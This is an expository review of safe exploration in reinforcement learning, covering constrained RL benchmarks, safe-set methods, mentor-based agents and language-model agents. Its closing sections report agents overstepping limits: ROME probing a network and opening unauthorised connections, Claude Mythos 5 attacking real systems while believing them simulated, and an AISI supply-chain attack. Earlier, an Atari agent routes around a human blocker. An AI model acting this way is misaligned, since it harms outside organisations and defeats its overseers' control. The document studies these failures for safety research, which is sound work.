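| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly complied with the constraints by the end of training, but they gave up most of the reward. In the six environments with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero to three decimal places, and avoiding clutter is easy for a robot that never learns its task. CPO kept most of the reward, but more than half of the violation remained. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors that mattered more in these harder environments. They also left out the learned failure estimate and tuned every algorithm by hand, so the ranking does not settle how CPO compares with the other methods. Stooke and colleagues improved on the best of these results the next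 year.

The last column matters most for exploration. Throughout training, the Lagrangian agents still acted unsafely about a quarter as often as the PPO agents, which had no incentive to avoid doing so. Even an agent that met the budget exactly in every episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps in the 10 million training steps given to the two simpler robots. Ray and colleagues saw such repeated accidents as a basic limit of algorithms that learn only from fresh experience.

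### The objection that constraints only move the problem

A designer who can write a wrong reward function can also write a wrong cost function. On this view, constraints move part of the problem of telling an agent what people want into the cost function, without solving it. For example, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task includes a fragile vase, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it, so a robot can satisfy the constraints perfectly and still smash the vase.

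Ray and colleagues replied that designers need not write the cost function by hand, because techniques that learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function too. They also conjectured that separating "do" from "don't" makes both easier to learn, and that prohibitions carry over better from one task to another. A cost for hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for learning to assemble a different one. This is a good reason to keep the two signals apart, but Ray and colleagues did not test either conjecture, and a learned cost function can also fail to penalise breaking the vase.

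### Hubinger, Shah and Ray on the meaning of "safe exploration"

In 2019 and 2020, the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about the purpose of this kind of research, and Alex Ray, who had helped build Safety Gym, joined the debate.

Both used a distinction that Shah had drawn. *Within-episode exploration* is part of the learned policy's behavior, as when an agent looks around a new maze to find the exit in the current episode. *Across-episode exploration*, such as epsilon-greedy, comes from the training algorithm, which makes the agent try things so that later policies improve, even if the current episode goes worse.

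Shah said that safe exploration in machine learning usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Hubinger thought this was unclear without specifying whose accident it is. To an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident, and that covers most of AI safety. For a model with goals of its own, an accident is a result that conflicts with those goals. Preventing this second kind of accident makes the model more capable, so a model with the wrong goals will pursue them more effectively.

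Hubinger still thought the existing research useful for making across-episode exploration less harmful, so that nobody has to crash a real car to collect data on crashes. But that research leaves out a kind of exploration Hubinger considered important, which is exploring to learn the intended goal. Suppose a model has trained in mazes where a green arrow marks the exit, and has learned to look for arrows. In a larger maze where the arrow is away from the exit, it will explore to find the arrow, but it won't try both the arrow and the exit to learn which one its designers meant.

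Shah defended the usual definition for the systems people were then training. A company training a self-driving car, for example, wants to avoid any collisions during training, and its engineers can use what they already know to guide the process, such as by having a person step in or by ruling out some actions. The engineer's point of view is the useful one here, and Shah argued that all the algorithms in Safety Gym reflected it. Shah agreed that the definition fits powerful AI systems poorly, but wanted a different name for the risk that agents deceive or harm people by exploring, which seemed to be an almost unrelated problem.

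Ray did not strongly prefer either use of the term. People learn without episodes, so Ray expected the boundary between the two kinds of exploration to blur, along with the boundary between accidents and lesser harms, such as movements that wear out a robot arm. Ray also repeated a joke about how many collisions current methods need before they learn to avoid a wall. An agent that needs fewer trials has fewer accidents, so for now making learning more efficient probably also makes it safer, although Ray thought the two goals might later conflict.

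Hubinger is right that no cost budget will reveal a mistaken goal. But even if the problem is one of capability, a car that learns by trial and error does not become competent enough to avoid crashes until after its first one, so people nearby are at risk while it learns.

### Safe sets

An agent can predict which actions are safe and try only those, instead of learning from accidents. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, does this for a bandit problem. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes how SafeOpt puts a confidence interval around the safety of each option and tries only options that are safe with high probability. SafeOpt judges safety by the lower end of the interval, unlike UCB1, which is optimistic and judges an arm by the upper end. Using the lower end is *pessimism*, which treats an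 uncertain action as if it were as bad as the evidence allows.

The method needs a safe starting point and some reason to think that similar options are similarly safe. Suppose a machine's safety score must be at least 4 and changes by at most 2 for each unit an operator turns a dial. If the score at the present setting is at least 10, every setting within 3 units is safe. If further measurements show that the score there is at least 12, the safe range grows to 4 units. The operator can then measure near the edge of that range and extend it again.

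In an MDP, the agent also needs a safe path to each new state and a safe way back, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover did. Murali and colleagues' agent heads for states that are certainly safe and border on states that might be safe. They proved that, with high probability, it never enters an unsafe state. In a simulation of Martian terrain, it never drove onto ground steeper than 29 degrees, while an older method did so once. But the method assumes that the outcome of every move and a limit on how abruptly the slope can change are known in advance. A sudden cliff would violate the second assumption, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

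A safe set may also stop growing before it includes the best policy. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows that exploration ends when data from inside the set can no longer reduce the uncertainty outside it. The agent will never reach a high-reward region that lies beyond states it can't certify as safe from inside the set.

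### SOOPER

Methods with safe sets have mostly worked on small problems. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to robots controlled by neural networks. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a fallback policy that is safe but not very good, which engineers might get from a simulator or old data. SOOPER also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

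Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. That estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. The agent may go ahead only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q_c$ is the pessimistic estimate. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

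Suppose the budget is 10 and 6 has already been used. If the worst-case future cost is 3 after discounting, the total is 9 and the agent may act. If it is 4, the total reaches 10 and the fallback policy takes control. The check looks one action ahead, so if the agent acts at a total of 9, the fallback policy can still take over afterward and finish within the budget, on average, even if the worst plausible model is the true one.

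Finding the worst plausible model exactly is too hard, so SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost of each step. In practice, it measures uncertainty by how much several trained neural networks disagree. It also adds a bonus for the same uncertainty when planning for reward, which makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. SOOPER plans inside the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives only a low estimate of what the fallback policy would have earned. This encourages behavior that is both safe and better than the fallback policy's. Wendl and colleagues proved that every episode's policy meets the budget with high probability, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

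SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five simulated test tasks, where the fallback policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. It did at least as well as any rival method that also stayed within the budget. SOOPER was then used to train a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting from a policy made in a simulator. In five runs with different random seeds, the car ended with about twice the starting policy's reward and kept to its constraint throughout.

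The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with known constants and has normally distributed noise, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the fallback policy is safe under every model consistent with the initial data. The budget still limits expected cost, not the chance of entering a particular state. The car also returned to a starting position after each run. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from one continuous run without resets, which is how an agent must learn if people can't undo its mistakes.

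### Guarantees for every policy in training

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter standard to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the training algorithm adjusts the model to get better judgements. Chen and colleagues maximise helpfulness subject to a minimum level of harmlessness, and they require every version of the model that produces answers during training to meet that minimum. This includes the slightly altered versions that the algorithm tries in order to work out how to improve the model.

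One method adds the term η log m to the objective, where m is the margin by which the model exceeds the safety minimum. The slope of this term is η/m, so it pushes the model away from the minimum ten times as hard at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. The algorithm uses a low estimate of the margin and never takes a step that could use up more than half of it.

In a test on a language model with 3 billion parameters, a Lagrangian method broke the constraint in 43.5% of its updates. The new method never broke it in three runs, and its smallest estimated margin was 0.025. It raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the Lagrangian method. Training adjusted only eight parameters, but the settings imply that a full run of 300 updates uses about 157 million judgements, which Chen and colleagues simulated with other models. The constraint applies to the average answer, so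 a model that satisfies it may still give some harmful answers.

The method, like most with guarantees of this kind, needs a starting model that is already safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compares what can be guaranteed with different amounts of prior knowledge. If the learner knows a policy that stays strictly within every limit, and knows how close that policy comes to each one, then with high probability no policy it runs breaks a constraint. If it knows only the policy, it can estimate those margins cautiously and keep the guarantee. If it knows neither, it has to search for a safe policy first, and the guarantee is only that total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts, which may still be too much where a single violation is fatal.

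## Unknown dangers, human help and language-model agents, 2017 to 2026

SOOPER begins with a policy that engineers already know to be safe, and the designer of a constrained MDP tells the agent what counts as a cost. A learner in an unfamiliar environment may have neither form of help. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues, the learner has to choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no evidence about which is which.

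Let the two rewards be 1 and 0 per step, and let p be the probability that the agent takes the first action. Over T steps, it loses (1 − p)(T − 1) on average if the first action is the good one, and p(T − 1) if the second is. These losses add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. Over a million steps, every agent therefore loses about 500,000 or more on average in one of the two environments. Optimism or pessimism doesn't change this, because the agent has no evidence about either action.

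### An agent that tries everything

One response could be to set a weaker goal, allowing an agent to make mistakes early on as long as it eventually acts as well as possible in whatever situation it has reached. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this goal is ruinous under a fairly mild assumption.

Their theorem covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including environments that never restart and environments too complicated to be MDPs. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that policy π can expect in environment ν after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect from there. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment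 and with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Big]=0$$

Both values are calculated from the agent's own history. A robot in a pit it can never leave gets no reward, whatever it does. The best possible policy would also get none from there, so the difference is zero and the robot counts as optimal. Ordinary regret would compare it with a robot that never fell in.

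The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment leads to almost the maximum reward for the rest of time. Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues proved that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

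To see how the proof works, suppose the agent keeps returning to the edge of a cliff and has jumped exactly n times. Some computable environment matches the true one until jump n + 1, then gives maximum reward forever. If the agent never jumps again, it can never tell the two apart, and in the second environment it falls short of the best policy forever, which contradicts the definition. So it must jump again, and the same argument applies to every plan in every situation that keeps recurring. If each jump is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving k jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. At ε = 0.001, this bound is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 jumps.

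A similar result covers agents whose shortfall goes to zero only on average, such as a version of Thompson sampling for general environments. Neither result shows when either outcome will happen. The second outcome, "incapacitated", need not be as bad as it sounds, because it also covers an agent whose owners have blocked its access to every hazard. Cohen and colleagues chose the word because an advanced agent that can find no way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its powers.

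### Whether good prior knowledge is enough

People do not try everything. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. An agent with sensible prior beliefs could likewise decide that some experiments are not worth running.

Cohen and colleagues agree and give an example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 per step from then on. The agent assigns a 1 in 2 chance to the date never coming and a 1 in 4 chance to it having already come, and it multiplies future rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date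 will never come is 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

If the date was step 200, the agent forgoes half a point per step from then on. It is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. The reply is therefore a good one, but the agent's safety now depends on its prior. An agent that has a steady 0.5 available and puts the chance of Heaven at 60% will take the gamble, and if the true odds are much worse, it will learn this only after reaching Hell. The agent therefore needs a source of accurate beliefs about dangers it has never met.

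### Blocking dangerous actions

In 2017, *Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, tested the simplest version of the human oversight that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed. A person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action, and a safe action replaced it in the game. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over.

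The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

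Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them never reduced their rate to zero. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, forgot, and had to re-enter it to relearn. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, where points came more easily. In an early run, the blocker stopped the agent's usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The blocker did not recognise this as dangerous. Twenty minutes of correcting labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

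Labelling also took too much time. The total is the time per decision multiplied by the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the network. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. A trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and at that rate the same 120 examples would take 110 days. The blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is more careful. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

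Researchers are still trying to reduce the human supervision that robot training requires. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns alongside the robot and decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person remains ready to take over.

### Asking a mentor

Blocking works only if the overseer can recognise a dangerous action. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because they would never think of it, and may fail to see the danger when an agent starts on it. Their agent, *Mentee*, therefore hands control to a *mentor* instead of exploring by itself. The mentor is a person or trusted system that shows the agent what to do.

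Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it calculates the change in those beliefs, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, that it would expect if the mentor acted for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. When it acts itself, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it can do better.

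This guarantee also compares Mentee with a mentor in the same position, so it still holds if Mentee has fallen into a trap, because the mentor would be stuck there as well. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, because a bad generalisation could still destroy the agent while it is exploiting. They tested an approximate version on a 10 by 10 grid containing traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

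Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) used a stricter standard in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They judged an agent by its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, so a small average risk is not enough.

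Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The mentor's policy may vary so much from place to place that the agent cannot learn it from a limited number of questions.

The problem is solvable if two conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, and knowledge must carry over between similar states. For example, a doctor who has judged a 3 mm spot on an X-ray has learned something about a 3.1 mm spot. This second condition is called *local generalisation*. Formally, if the mentor took some action in state s′, then taking it in state s is less safe than the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between the two states, where L is a constant.

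In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the method from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with traps and no resets. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then looks for a nearby state in which it once asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If there is none within a distance ε, it asks again and copies the answer. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. With n as the number of dimensions in the description of a state, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

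$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

A run of a million steps with n = 1 shows where this comes from, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent asks about 32,000 random questions, which limits the learning algorithm's mistakes to about 32. The distance ε is 0.001, so each mistake happens very close to a state where the action was right and adds at most about 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 3%. The agent can lose up to a million steps of reward in a catastrophe, so the expected loss is about 32,000.

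This regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path. It correctly assigns a loss of T − 1 to an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven.

But the exponent quickly approaches 1 as n grows. For n = 10, the formula gives 534,000 questions in a million steps, more than one every other step. To get down to one question in ten, the agent needs 10,000 steps if n = 1 and $10^{22}$ if n = 10, and describing a hospital ward or a busy street would take many more than ten numbers. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is, which remains an open problem, and that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with some data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

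### Predicting outcomes before acting

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Because the model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, the agent can predict that a command will erase a disk without having to run the command. But it also works on real systems, where such commands do permanent damage.

One way to use this knowledge is to have the model predict what an action will do before taking it. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could do this on websites and desktop software. Shown a screen, an action and two possible next screens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the right one 86% of the time. When it had to plan a whole task, only 65% of its plans agreed with the correct procedure. When it could read the relevant tutorial, which serves the same purpose here as the book about tigers, 95% did.

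In the full method, the agent proposes several actions, uses tutorials to help predict several steps ahead for each, ranks the predicted results and takes the best action. This improved task success over other methods by up to 23.4% on one benchmark and 16.3% on another. These figures measure task completion, not how many irreversible mistakes the predictions prevented.

General knowledge also doesn't include the details of a particular machine. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a predictor wrongly assumes that a setting on the computer points to a work folder, so it approves a clean-up command that deletes system files.

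### Training agents to explore

An agent could learn about such a setting by exploring it first, but ordinary training discourages exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, gave them no task, and told them to find out what they could in 100 steps. They prepared a list of facts about each setting, such as the places and objects in a house, and scored each agent by the share it discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5% before reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks, and 18.8% afterward. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%.

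The researchers call this fault premature exploitation, and it resembles a greedy bandit policy settling on an arm too soon. To correct it, they mixed in one round of training that rewards discovery for every five that reward finished tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success when acting at once | Success when exploring first |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
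| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the model that had learned to explore. The mixed training also cut the rate of repeated actions in failed attempts from 63.4% to 24.9%. But mistakes in these worlds harm nobody, and the exploration reward counts discoveries without subtracting for damage. On a real computer, the same reward would encourage a model to run an unfamiliar command to find out what it does.

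Training can already produce harmful actions without any reward for exploring. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes security alerts that the developers traced to the model's own actions. The model had probed an internal network and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The developers concluded that reinforcement learning can lead an agent to behave this way spontaneously. Such logs record what an agent did but don't show whether it was trying something out or repeating what had worked before.

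### Tests that reached real systems

A simulation protects outsiders only while the agent's actions stay inside it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

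Anthropic first thought the models had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones. After a longer investigation, it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read each piece as a sign of a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

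In another incident, a research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it carried on. A model can keep a false starting belief despite much contrary evidence, especially when giving it up would mean abandoning the task. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

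The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a security test with open internet access and some safety filters turned off took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

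Anthropic's reruns raise doubts about methods that work by giving the agent better information. Information would be enough for the cleaning robot of 2016, which would never put a wet mop in a socket once it knew what would happen. But Mythos 5 kept attacking even as it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so a mentor who could only warn it, without proof, might have changed little.
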